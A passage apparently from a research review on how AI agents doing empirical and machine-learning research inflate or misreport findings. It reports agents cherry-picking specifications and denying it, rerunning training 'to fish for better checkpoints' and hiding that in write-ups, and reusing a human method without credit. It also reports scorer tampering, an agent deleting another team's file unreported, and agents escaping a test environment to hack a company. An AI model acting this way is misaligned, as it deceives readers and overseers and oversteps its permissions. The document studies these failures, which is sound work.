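| Codex, told to seek support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

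Claude Code's verdicts went from 10% support under one prompt to 90% under the other, while the estimates in its tables changed little and were mostly null under both. Someone who read only the conclusions would have thought that the evidence had reversed.

This limits what a reader can learn from checking the numbers. Every p-value and effect size in such a paper may be correct, and rerunning the code would reproduce them, but the abstract would still be misleading. A meta-analyst who extracts all the estimates and ignores the prose would be fairly safe if the paper includes the whole table, but policymakers and journalists mostly read the conclusions.

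The evidence that the estimates stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that the verdicts changed. With 20 runs per prompt, the experiment could have missed a moderate shift in the estimates. Codex's share of significant results in the opposite direction fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choice of models, but a search for support could also produce fewer contrary results. Neither this drop nor a moderate shift in the estimates would come close to justifying the jump from 10% to 90% in Claude Code's verdicts.

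Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to missing decision rules. When Claude Code was told to seek support, 12 of its 20 plans had no explicit rule for reaching a verdict, and at least 10 of those 12 runs found support. But 9 plans also lacked a rule under the neutral prompt. And because 18 of the 20 runs told to seek support found it, at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have done so, compared with none of the 11 with a rule under the neutral prompt. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan changed more, falling from 10 to 2, which suggests that having a rule in the plan mattered less than applying it.

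In one run, the agent's main specification called for a test on a combined index of policy support. The result was insignificant, so the agent switched to a looser rule based on counting results. In another run, the agent declared the hypothesis supported because 16 of 18 main effects pointed in the predicted direction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 18 effects came from largely the same data and could easily have leaned the same way by chance.

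A third version of the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, but did not ask for a particular result. Among the human teams, those with anti-immigration views had reported slightly more negative effects than neutral teams, averaging −0.013 standard deviations compared with −0.001. Both agents averaged −0.008 without the stated belief and −0.007 with it. Gunsilius and colleagues also found that the latest models are hard to steer with this kind of persona. So a user's opinions may affect an agent's analysis less than the result the user asks for.

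### The analysis that an agent chooses to report

The percentages in the immigration experiment cover every model that an agent ran, but a paper usually leads with one or two. An agent could run the same models under every prompt and still choose which one to report in the abstract based on the results.

In experiments published in November 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues measured this choice directly with newer models. To estimate the selection multiplier from the previous section, they run the agent's chosen analysis on random parts of the data and note which parts give a p-value at least as small as the original. They then give those parts and others to fresh copies of the agent. If the copies pick the same analysis more often on the parts where it gave a small p-value, the results are influencing the choice.

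They applied this to data on immigration and welfare attitudes from the same line of research that Alizadeh and colleagues used. An agent running GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its own search. On the minimum-wage data from the previous section, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when that analysis looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time, so its p-value needed no correction for selection, though the specification could still be a bad one.

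Agents sometimes selected strongly on the results and denied it, so a paper's statement that its agent did not search is poor evidence. Which model the authors used matters more, but readers often don't know. In the test from the first section, on data with no real effects, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. Even if GPT-6.1-Sol found every true effect, the likelihood ratio of a significant result from it could be at most 1.14.

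Analytical choices can also begin before there is a dataset to analyse. Social scientists now use language models to turn text into data, for example by classifying speeches by topic. Balani and Panda cite a 2025 study by Baumann and colleagues, who repeated 37 such tasks with 18 models. The choice of model and prompt wording changed the labels enough to reverse some statistical conclusions. An agent could try several classifiers and keep the one that gives p = 0.03, and a list of regression specifications would not show that it had tried the others.

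### Misreading the same numbers

In an experiment published in September 2026, Balani and Panda tested how prompts change a language model's interpretation of results. They wrote four fixed summaries of a study's statistics and paired each with four prompts. The model ran no analyses, so the prompts could not change the p-values, effect sizes or sample sizes. It gave 30 responses to each combination, 480 in all, and a second model judged whether each interpretation was correct. The percentages below are the shares of responses judged incorrect.

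| What the summary contained | Neutral prompt | Asked for honesty | Asked for the strongest positive case | Asked only for criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect due to another variable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A null result from a large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| A null result from a small sample | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

When the prompt asked for a positive case, the model almost never invented an effect. Its errors came with the small sample, which was too small to distinguish a true null from a missed effect. The model usually didn't claim a positive finding there, but it wrongly called the result a credible null. In the terms of *Intelligence Without Integrity*, this looks more like a failure of intelligence than of integrity, though the pressure in the prompt seems to have triggered it.

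The harsh prompt changed how the model treated good evidence more than the favourable prompt did. In the summary with a real effect, the main coefficient had a p-value of about 10⁻²¹. With the harsh prompt, the model still cast doubt on the finding in 29 of 30 responses, citing the sample size or calling the effects suspiciously similar across tasks. Reviewers who ask an AI to find everything wrong with a paper can therefore expect serious-sounding objections even to good papers.

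The judge may have wrongly counted some of these responses as errors. Doubts about unusually uniform effects can be reasonable, and the judge had the correct interpretation while the first model did not. The judge's labels also contradict each other. It marked 97% of these responses as wrong, but it also marked all of them as skewed only in tone, a label reserved for responses whose conclusion is essentially right.

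Tone shifted much more often than content. When asked for the strongest positive case, the model described the null result from a large sample in overly positive or negative language in 90% of responses, although it never misstated the finding. A hurried reader could be misled by a report in which every statement was true.

### Agreement among agents

Readers often treat agreement between independent analyses as a sign of reliability in itself, and agents make such agreement easy to produce. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, studied this in March 2026 with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trading records for a large American stock-market fund, more than 7 billion rows, and tested six hypotheses about how the market for the fund had changed. Most took about an hour. Gao and Xiao isolated the agents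 from one another because agents in a trial run could look at one another's files.

The agents agreed closely when the question defined what to measure. All 150 found that the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed, and the middle half of their estimates lay within 0.43 percentage points a year of each other. But when asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%. Both results can be correct, because the price of a share rose over the period. A paper by any of these agents would have given a precise answer, but its p-value and sample size would not have shown that at least four in ten of the other agents found a change in the opposite direction.

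Gao and Xiao then gave the agents two rounds of feedback. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. In the second round, each agent saw the five reports that AI reviewers had rated highest and could revise its work. Among agents using similar measures, the spread fell by 80% to 99% for the hypotheses on which they converged. For two of the six hypotheses, the overall spread grew because only some agents adopted new methods from the top reports.

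The convergence came mainly from copying. At first, 87 agents judged whether prices had become more efficient by using autocorrelation, which measures how well one price change predicts the next. After seeing top reports that used another measure, the variance ratio, 62 of them switched to it. The agents had learned nothing new about the market, and the top reports were ranked there because other language models had rated them highly.

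The statistics of averages show how little such agreement can be worth. If n estimates have equally large errors, and any two errors have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as this number of independent estimates:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The 150 agents would count as about nine independent analysts at a correlation of 0.1, and as two at 0.5. A small spread in their results doesn't show that the correlation is low, because agents that all make the same mistake also agree. All 150 also used the same records, so a flaw in those records, or an unusual decade, would mislead them all.

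Humans imitate each other too. In the study on which Gao and Xiao based theirs, 164 research teams tested similar hypotheses on European data, and feedback over four stages reduced the spread of their estimates by 47%. But human teams start with different training and habits, whereas agents using the same model often chose the same methods before any feedback. All 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio to measure market efficiency, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the period-to-period changes that are common among human researchers. If several laboratories use the same model, their papers may agree because their agents chose the same methods.

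The experiments conflict on whether agents are more uniform than people. Gao and Xiao cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which 158 instances of GPT-5.2 used only a narrow set of methods. But AI analysts given a single research question can differ in their control variables, type of regression, standard errors and handling of time periods. In the immigration experiment, Codex's models were much more alike than those of the human teams, while Claude Code's were about as varied. Despite that variety, Claude Code's main model usually included both the number of immigrants and the rate of new arrivals, a combination found in none of the 342 human models.

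Disagreement between agents may be more informative than agreement. The agents' split over trading volume showed that the question was ambiguous, much as the human reanalyses in SCORE showed how far results depend on the analyst. This information is lost if the agents see an example of a good answer before they report. To use agreement as evidence, a reader needs to know whether the agents worked separately, which models they ran and how their answers differed before any feedback.

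### Sample size and plans

In most of these experiments, the p-value, the effect size or the interpretation changed. They could show little about sample size because the agents couldn't collect more data, though the agents could choose which data to use. In half of its runs with a neutral prompt, Claude Code limited the immigration analysis to 13 countries used in an earlier study, as a quarter of the human teams had done. When told to hold anti-immigration views, it tended to include more countries. Italy, Austria and Portugal each appeared at least 35 percentage points more often, but with only 20 runs per prompt, each of these differences could be due to chance. A larger sample in an agent's paper may therefore reflect how the request was worded.

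The immigration experiment is the most informative about preregistration, because each agent wrote a plan. The agents planned more thorough analyses than the humans did. Their plans implied an average of about 20 models per run for Claude Code and 19 for Codex, compared with 10 per human team. Claude Code's plans also often included checks that no human plan mentioned, such as repeating the analysis with one country left out each time.

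The agents often departed from their plans. Every Claude Code run used more models than planned, 2.6 times as many on average. Codex ran about as many as planned on average, but three of its runs stopped after two models. Human teams departed from their plans too, running 1.8 times as many models as planned. The agents' plans were also weaker than a real preregistration, because the data were already in their working folders.

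The main problem in the confirmatory runs was that the agents often ignored the plan's standard for support when drawing conclusions. Comparing the planned models with the reported ones would have missed this. A useful check would compare the final conclusion with that standard.

### Null results in experiments and in everyday use

With neutral prompts, agents kept their estimates stable on the four null studies and usually found no support for the immigration hypothesis. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) found that nudging agents towards a wanted result had little effect on their overall accuracy in reproducing published papers, but made them less accurate when the data or code was missing.

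*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* suggests the opposite. It reports, based on the experience of scientists who use AI in their work, that AI rarely delivers a null result. The 85% suppression rate in the previous section is an assumption in the paper's simulation, so the bias calculated from it does not measure bias in real papers. The scientists' experience also does not show how many of the missing nulls were true nulls, since an AI that tests good ideas should find effects more often.

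The wording of requests could explain much of the difference. Scientists seldom ask an AI to test one fixed hypothesis with no preference about the answer. They are more likely to ask what is interesting in their data, which is closer to Gunsilius and colleagues' request for a compelling finding. That request also lets the agent choose the hypothesis, which gives it many more ways to reach a positive result.

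The controlled experiments may also make agents look better than they are. Asher and colleagues used published null results, and the immigration question is well known from the original paper and the human many-team study. The expected answers could have been in the models' training data, and agents in the immigration experiment could also search the web. Repeating a known null result is an easier test of honesty than reporting an unpublished one to a user who has spent a year collecting the data. Simulated data avoid this problem, and agents reported false positives most often in the experiments that used them.

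Results also differ between the studies on which agents resist pressure. An explicit instruction to seek support changed most of Claude Code's verdicts but few of Codex's. In the newer minimum-wage test, the Claude model kept to one specification while the GPT model selected favourable results. Differences in tasks and prompts may explain this, as may the change of models between June and November. Either way, a reader can't infer much from the name of the agent in a paper's methods section.

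### Beyond a single session

In all of these experiments, the pressure came only from the prompt, and the agents were not rewarded for significant results or penalized for null ones. Alizadeh and colleagues gave each run no memory of earlier runs, and they note that their experiment covers only short workflows, without the repeated revision and review that most papers go through. An agent trained or selected for high scores might search for favourable results without being prompted to.

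Users can also apply pressure over several turns. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude cases in which a person sees the results and changes the request, because they can rerun an agent but not its user. In ordinary work, someone who gets a null result may ask for another control variable, then a different subgroup, then a shorter period. Each request is reasonable, and an agent that would refuse to p-hack might carry out all of them.

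A person can also run an agent repeatedly and choose which report to use. About 10% of Claude Code's neutral runs on the immigration question found support. If that is the true rate, 20 runs have an 88% chance of producing at least one supportive report, and getting the first takes ten runs on average. The median cost of an agent's first report in Gao and Xiao's experiment was $3.17, so ten runs at that price would cost about $32.

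If a user ran an agent several times with the same neutral prompt and kept only one report, the agent behind that report would have followed its instructions. An auditor who read its whole transcript would find nothing wrong, because it would contain no pressure on the agent and perhaps no search through alternative analyses. Anthropic's survey found that social scientists who use coding agents post more working papers. That may reflect who adopts these tools, and the survey doesn't show how many unreported analyses lie behind each paper.

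## Tests of research agents that are rewarded for a score

Many research systems make several attempts and keep whichever scores best, so agents can also pursue good results without being asked to. This is most common in machine learning, where the main evidence for a new method is usually its score on a benchmark, a standard dataset with an agreed measure of performance. Researchers train the method on one part of the data, compare versions of it on a second part (the validation set), and measure the final version once on a third (the test set). A high test score plays much the same role as a small p-value in other fields. It is easy to check, but is good evidence only if nobody used the test set to decide what to report.

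### Four faults in automated machine learning research

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four faults. Both are open-source systems that take a project from an idea to a finished paper. The language models behind such systems may have been trained on real benchmarks, so the researchers invented a task, which was to find a method for learning a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

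An agent can get a good score by picking an easy test. Luo and colleagues gave research agents 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, under random names and in random order, and asked them to choose four. The only clue to difficulty was an invented record score for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. When The AI Scientist v2 could see these scores, 47% of its selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. It chose before running any experiments, so it may have taken a high record as a sign that a dataset was well studied. The resulting paper would still report a score from an unusually easy test. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list about 80% of the time, which is careless but doesn't favour good results.

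The second fault was data leakage, where information from the test set gets into training. To detect it, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. Agent Laboratory exceeded this ceiling in one of 20 runs, by one point. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it in five of 20, and in four of those it reported between 97% and 100%. The systems had tested their methods on part of the data, or on new datasets they had made up, and some of the papers didn't mention it. Neither system had looked at the test answers. Readers of an ordinary paper don't know the ceiling, so they would have less reason to doubt such a score. They would also get the sample size wrong if they assumed the system had used the whole test set.

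To test for the third fault, misuse of metrics, the study let the systems choose between two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. Errors planted in the test labels made results look worse on one measure than on the other. The systems showed no clear preference for the measure that made results look better, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, and usually reported both when the prompt listed the colour measure first. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others, such as training loss.

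The clearest problem was that both systems have access to the test results when they compare finished experiments and pick the best one. Luo and colleagues gave this selection step sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score.

| System | Test scores | Picked the best on training and validation | Picked the worst on training and validation |
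|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

The winning test score overstates how good the method is because it was picked as the best of several. If five methods all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors on a test of 1,000 items are independent, the best of the five will score about 81.5% on average. That difference matters if the paper claims an improvement of a point or two. The problem arises because the designers gave the selection step access to the test results. Hiding those results from that step would fix it, but a more capable language model might not.

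### What an auditor can find in the paper

Luo and colleagues also had a language model look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which contained it. Where a fault was rare or absent, as with data leakage, they planted it in the code and logs. Given only each project's paper, the model flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Given the code and the logs of the whole process too, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones, a ratio of 2.6. Its accuracy rose from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 74%.

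Even the better-informed auditor was wrong often enough to need a human check. If one paper in five has a given fault, a paper that this auditor flags has a 39% chance of having it. The auditor was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and current models would probably make better use of the same logs. They have less room to improve when they see only the paper, because a paper that leaves out the discarded experiments doesn't contain the evidence of selection.

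### One idea, many programs

A benchmark score can also mislead when the test is fair, because it measures only one program that implements the paper's idea, and another program written from the same description might score differently. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured this variation in 3,048 attempts by agents to implement ideas for classifying rows of data.

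Their main comparison covered 18 tasks with four ideas each, such as filtering out some of the input features. Agents wrote five programs for each idea. The researchers selected the idea with the best average score and kept its highest-scoring program. Other agents then wrote 12 new programs for each idea, and the researchers compared these with the selected program on new data. One set of agents had tight limits on the number of steps, and another worked in longer coding sessions.

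| Average gain over the baseline, in points of accuracy | Tight limits | Longer sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the data used to select it | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Selected program, on new data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea, on new data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A paper that reported the score used for selection would give the figures in the first row. Someone who implemented the idea from its description could expect the figures in the last row, which are between a seventh and a quarter as large. Some of the drop between the first two rows may reflect a change in the amount of training data. The last row also includes programs that failed to run, which Ning and colleagues counted as a loss of a tenth of the baseline accuracy.

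The gap between the selected program and the fresh ones came largely from a few tasks. On the median task it was about 0.03 points. When the researchers counted only programs that faithfully implemented the idea, removing one task cut the gap for the longer sessions from 0.33 points to 0.01. However, a search for the highest score is likely to pick the few ideas with large gaps.

Rerunning the selected code would not reveal the problem. Between 69% and 83% of programs scored exactly the same with all three random seeds. Programs that outscored others implementing the same idea also tended to outscore them on new data, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. The selected program may therefore be better than the alternatives, and its score may hold up in every test. But the improvement comes partly from coding details that the paper may not mention.

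Judging each idea by the average of several programs didn't clearly help the researchers choose better ideas. None of their four main tests found a significant difference, either between using one program and averaging five, or between using the best of three and averaging all three. An average would still give readers a fairer estimate of what the idea is worth. Ning and colleagues also cite the Discovery Certification Protocol, which tests the recovery of an outcome under matched limits on information. Their own comparison suggests a simple way to test a published idea by giving its written description to agents that have never seen the original code.

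### Selecting for truth and selecting for ratings

Selection can also make findings more reliable. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had language models propose hypotheses about two machine learning benchmarks. A typical hypothesis was that one change to a network's design helps more when another component is present. Both benchmarks have published results for every possible configuration, so the researchers could look up whether each hypothesis was true.

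On the first benchmark, 11% of all possible hypotheses were true. When Claude Sonnet proposed ten directly, 79% of them were true on average. When it drafted 30 and then chose ten in a separate step, 83% were true. The selected hypotheses were also less obvious, as measured by a score called excess truth:

excess truth = sum over hypotheses of (1 if true, 0 if false) − (probability expected by other models)

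A true hypothesis that the other models gave a 30% chance adds 0.7 to the total, and a false one with the same chance subtracts 0.3. The separate selection step raised the total by 1.77 per run. Yang and Shi had preregistered this test and two related ones, and all three gave p < 0.001 on fresh runs. The evidence is weaker than those p-values suggest, because all three tests used the same 24 runs of the selection procedure and the same hypotheses kept recurring. Allowing for the recurrence widened the 90% interval for the gain from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. The gain was not significant when the researchers measured surprise against Sonnet's own expectations.

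Yang and Shi used an automated search to find the two-step procedure, scoring candidate procedures by checking their hypotheses against the tables. Another search scored candidates by a language model's ratings of novelty and quality. The procedure it produced raised those ratings on both benchmarks and for all three models that generated hypotheses, but cut the share of true hypotheses by 46% to 68%. If the share started at 79%, cuts of that size would leave it between 25% and 43%. This result comes from one search, but it was preregistered and held in every comparison. The choice of reward seems to have mattered more than the amount of selection. Most research questions have no table of answers, so it is tempting to use ratings instead.

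The same project shows how a preregistered result can be wrong without any p-hacking. Yang and Shi's first measure of surprise was biased by the direction of a hypothesis. With that measure, several preregistered stages on both benchmarks supported the claim that Claude models did better after seeing the results of cheap experiments. A corrected measure refuted the claim. Preregistration kept the researchers from choosing a convenient analysis later, but it couldn't correct a fault in the measure they had committed to.

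### A research project with a score to beat

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks for research agents cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI that is closer to a full research project. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a method for improving an already trained language model, and the method had to beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

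Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. When they struggled to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

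Each write-up also described its method in detail and presented it as new, but left out that the method did little, already existed, or both. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the human paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. Its write-up didn't acknowledge the source, although the model had searched the starting code for the method's name. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of the first two models' misreporting was intentional and how much was confusion, but it would mislead readers either way.

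This was a single task with one human method for comparison, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport results. The agents in the two open-ended projects described in the first section instead settled on negative results early. Perhaps agents are more likely to inflate a result when they have a definite number to beat.

Cheating can make a score hard to interpret even for professional evaluators. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Research & Development World reported that one estimate, which excluded some of the runs, was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of its figures robust. It had access to the model's written reasoning, which readers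 of a paper usually don't have.

### Cheating rates on ordinary tasks

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, compares how often 20 models cheat. The share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranges from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes forms of cheating including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

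Some of this behaviour has a close parallel in research. An agent that tampers with a scorer might also change the code that computes a benchmark result. Deleting a colleague's file is a different kind of failure, and an agent that does it may still report p-values honestly. Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, and the 0.8% figure does not estimate the share of GPT-6.2 Astra's papers that contain inflated results. An agent that would never tamper with a scorer may not regard repeating a training run or choosing a convenient specification as cheating.

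In cybersecurity tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Cybersecurity tasks reward breaking into systems, so they may encourage this behaviour more than data analysis does.

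A low cheating rate is less reassuring when someone keeps only the best of many runs. The table below uses Gray Swan's rates, with the figure for Claude Fable 5.2 taken from InternetUA, and assumes the runs are independent.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of cheating in at least one of 20 runs | Chance in at least one of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% | 98% |
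| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% | Almost 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If cheating gives a higher score than honest work can reach, the highest-scoring run will be dishonest whenever any run in the set is. A laboratory that runs the most honest model in the table 100 times and keeps the highest-scoring run would then get a dishonest result more than half the time. The figure could be much lower on tasks where cheating is difficult or brings only a small advantage.

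### What training on a score teaches

Developers can also train a model on the scores a grader gives its attempts, which is called reinforcement learning. Work that scores well is usually also what the user wants, so it's hard to tell whether the model has learned to satisfy the grader or the user.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. This is direct evidence that training can strengthen a preference for the grader's wishes, but it comes from a single run, and developers normally add safety training before they release a model.

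*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for how traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if 100,000 training attempts are split evenly across ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 10,000 chances to earn a reward. If the attempts are split across 10,000 environments, it has only ten, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could succeed in all of them.

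Careful work also earns reward in most environments, so varied training doesn't necessarily produce reward-seeking. Whether it does probably depends on how often graders reward something that careful work wouldn't produce. InternetUA describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

None of these results comes from training an agent to write empirical papers, so applying them to research agents is an inference. If they carry over, agents trained by graders that favour small p-values or record benchmark scores might pursue those outcomes even when the user has no preference about the result. The low cheating rates of some recent models suggest that developers can limit this tendency, at least for the kinds of cheating they test. Graders that check claims against new data or a known answer should also encourage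 it less, as Yang and Shi's comparison of the two searches suggests.

Preregistration could have the same problem. An agent trained by a grader that rewards preregistered studies would learn to file plans. It might also learn to look at the data before filing them if the grader couldn't detect this.

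## Audits of papers written by AI systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could see what the agents did, but readers of a published paper see only the paper. Several groups have collected finished papers by AI systems, sometimes hundreds at once, and examined how much readers could trust them. Some groups had only the text, while others also had the agents' code and logs.

### Automated policy papers and their tournament

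Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), a project of the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich, had produced about 1,000 economics papers by April 2026. According to *Project APE*, a summary of the lab's methodology, the coding agent Claude Code chooses a policy question, downloads real data from public sources, runs the analysis, and drafts and revises the paper. In a six-stage review process, models from several other companies rank the ideas, audit the code and referee the papers. If the data are unavailable, the system is supposed to switch to another question instead of inventing numbers.

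The papers then compete in a tournament against each other and against published articles from top economics journals. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares two papers at a time and picks the better one. According to *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), its instructions are to favour new questions and credible methods, even when the result is null, and to penalise failed placebo tests, which check for an effect where there should be none. If the judge follows these instructions, a small p-value should help a paper less in this tournament than at many journals.

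The tournament ranks papers by a cautious score, the estimated quality minus three times its uncertainty, so a paper can't reach the top after a few lucky wins. It also reports Elo ratings, which come from chess. A paper rated d points below its opponent should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

In April 2026, the 981 AI papers with a score had an average Elo rating of 1,263, compared with 1,743 for the 41 human papers. With a gap of 480 points, an AI paper has about a 6% chance of beating a human one. This is consistent with *Scott's Mixtape*, Personal Learnings' guide to the economist Scott Cunningham's newsletter, which reports that AI papers won between 4.7% and 7.6% of their matches. The human papers came from leading journals, so the gap doesn't show how agents compare with the average economist. The judge may also have seen some of the human papers in training.

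### A p-hacking result that disappeared

In March 2026, Cunningham extracted all 651 papers the project had produced by then and used an OpenAI model to classify their methods and tables (*Claude Code 35*, Digital Humanities Now). He also ran a bunching test for p-hacking. The t-statistics spiked at 2, just above the significance threshold of 1.96, and 1.52 times as many results fell just above the threshold as just below it.

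Three days later, after a question from a reader, Cunningham withdrew the claim. He had calculated the t-statistics from rounded numbers in the papers, a problem Brodeur and colleagues had also met in economics manuscripts. For example, a coefficient of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01 give a t-statistic of exactly 2, but if both were rounded to two decimals, the true t-statistic could be anywhere between about 1 and 5. When he dropped the t-statistics of exactly 2, the ratio fell to 1.02, so the two sides were almost equal.

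The corrected figure is some evidence against slow p-hacking. However, some of the dropped statistics were probably real results just above 1.96, and removing them would lower the ratio. Also, as Faridani's examples showed, an agent can report the best of a thousand specifications without leaving a bump at the threshold. The project publishes its code and intermediate versions, so an auditor could rerun the analyses to get unrounded statistics and look for discarded specifications.

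A separate experiment by Cunningham suggests that the discarded work is worth reading. He gave 300 Claude agents data on minimum wages and primed them to expect different effects on employment. Personal Learnings reports that agents primed to expect job losses quietly changed their statistical method, extended the study period and redefined the treatment, which moved their results in the expected direction. The logs recorded specifications that a referee could not have learned about from the papers, because the agents had abandoned them when the results contradicted the expected sign.

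The standard errors in such papers may be too small even when the agents don't search for a better result. Many APE papers use difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed in places with and without a policy. Cunningham had agents apply one estimator of this kind to the same dataset 15 times, three times with each of five software packages. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.442, while the average reported standard error was 0.185. He attributed about 77% of the variation to the choice of package.

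Suppose one of those analyses reported an estimate of 0.363, which would be just significant with a standard error of 0.185. If the variation between analyses counted as a second, independent source of error, the combined standard error would be

√(0.185² + 0.442²) = 0.479

and the p-value would rise from 0.05 to about 0.45. A single dataset can't show how large this problem usually is, but the reported p-value would give no hint of it.

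Cunningham found the papers' presentation impressive. They usually named the exact effect they were estimating, and their figures and tables looked like those in human papers. In a later post, also on Personal Learnings, he said their wording was cautious and their code replicable. In human papers, a precisely stated question and cautious wording may suggest a careful author. If nearly every paper from the pipeline has these features, readers can't use them to tell its better papers from its worse ones.

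### Papers close to the existing literature

One feature did predict success in the tournament. Zampa compared the abstract of each paper with 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000, using a language model to measure how similar their meanings were. A paper's "literature support" is the average of

exp((s − 1) / τ)

over its 100 most similar abstracts, where s is the similarity and τ sets how quickly the weight falls as abstracts become less similar. At τ = 0.1, an identical abstract counts as 1, one with a similarity of 0.9 counts as 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.7 counts as only 0.05. Papers on well-worn topics therefore get high scores.

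Among AI-written papers, a one standard deviation increase in literature support was associated with a rating 45 Elo points higher (95% interval 7 to 83). That difference would raise a paper's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 56%. For human-written papers, the estimate was 11 points (−34 to 56). Zampa suggests that agents write better papers where their training data contain more examples to follow.

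The contrast with human papers is weak evidence, because the sample included only 41 human papers, all from top journals. The two slopes did not differ significantly for Elo ratings, though they did for the cautious score. The judge is also a language model and may rate familiar topics higher, at least in papers by AI.

Under either explanation, agents trained or selected to win such a tournament would have a reason to choose crowded topics. That could improve reliability if existing research makes it easier to pick plausible hypotheses. It could also produce many papers that test slight variations of the same claim, with readers seeing only those that did well.

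### Defects behind the manuscript

Comparing papers in a tournament doesn't establish whether the work took place as described. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to check this with ten scientists who had worked at US national laboratories. The scientists proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers, in fields including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and specified what a successful study would have to include. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, with no time limit, and produced 135 papers.

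An AI judge based on GPT-6-Astra checked the papers, code and logs to see whether the work was honest, whether all the required files were there, and whether the results met the scientist's standard. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed every integrity check, and one of those also had all the required files. None of the 135 fully met the scientist's standard.

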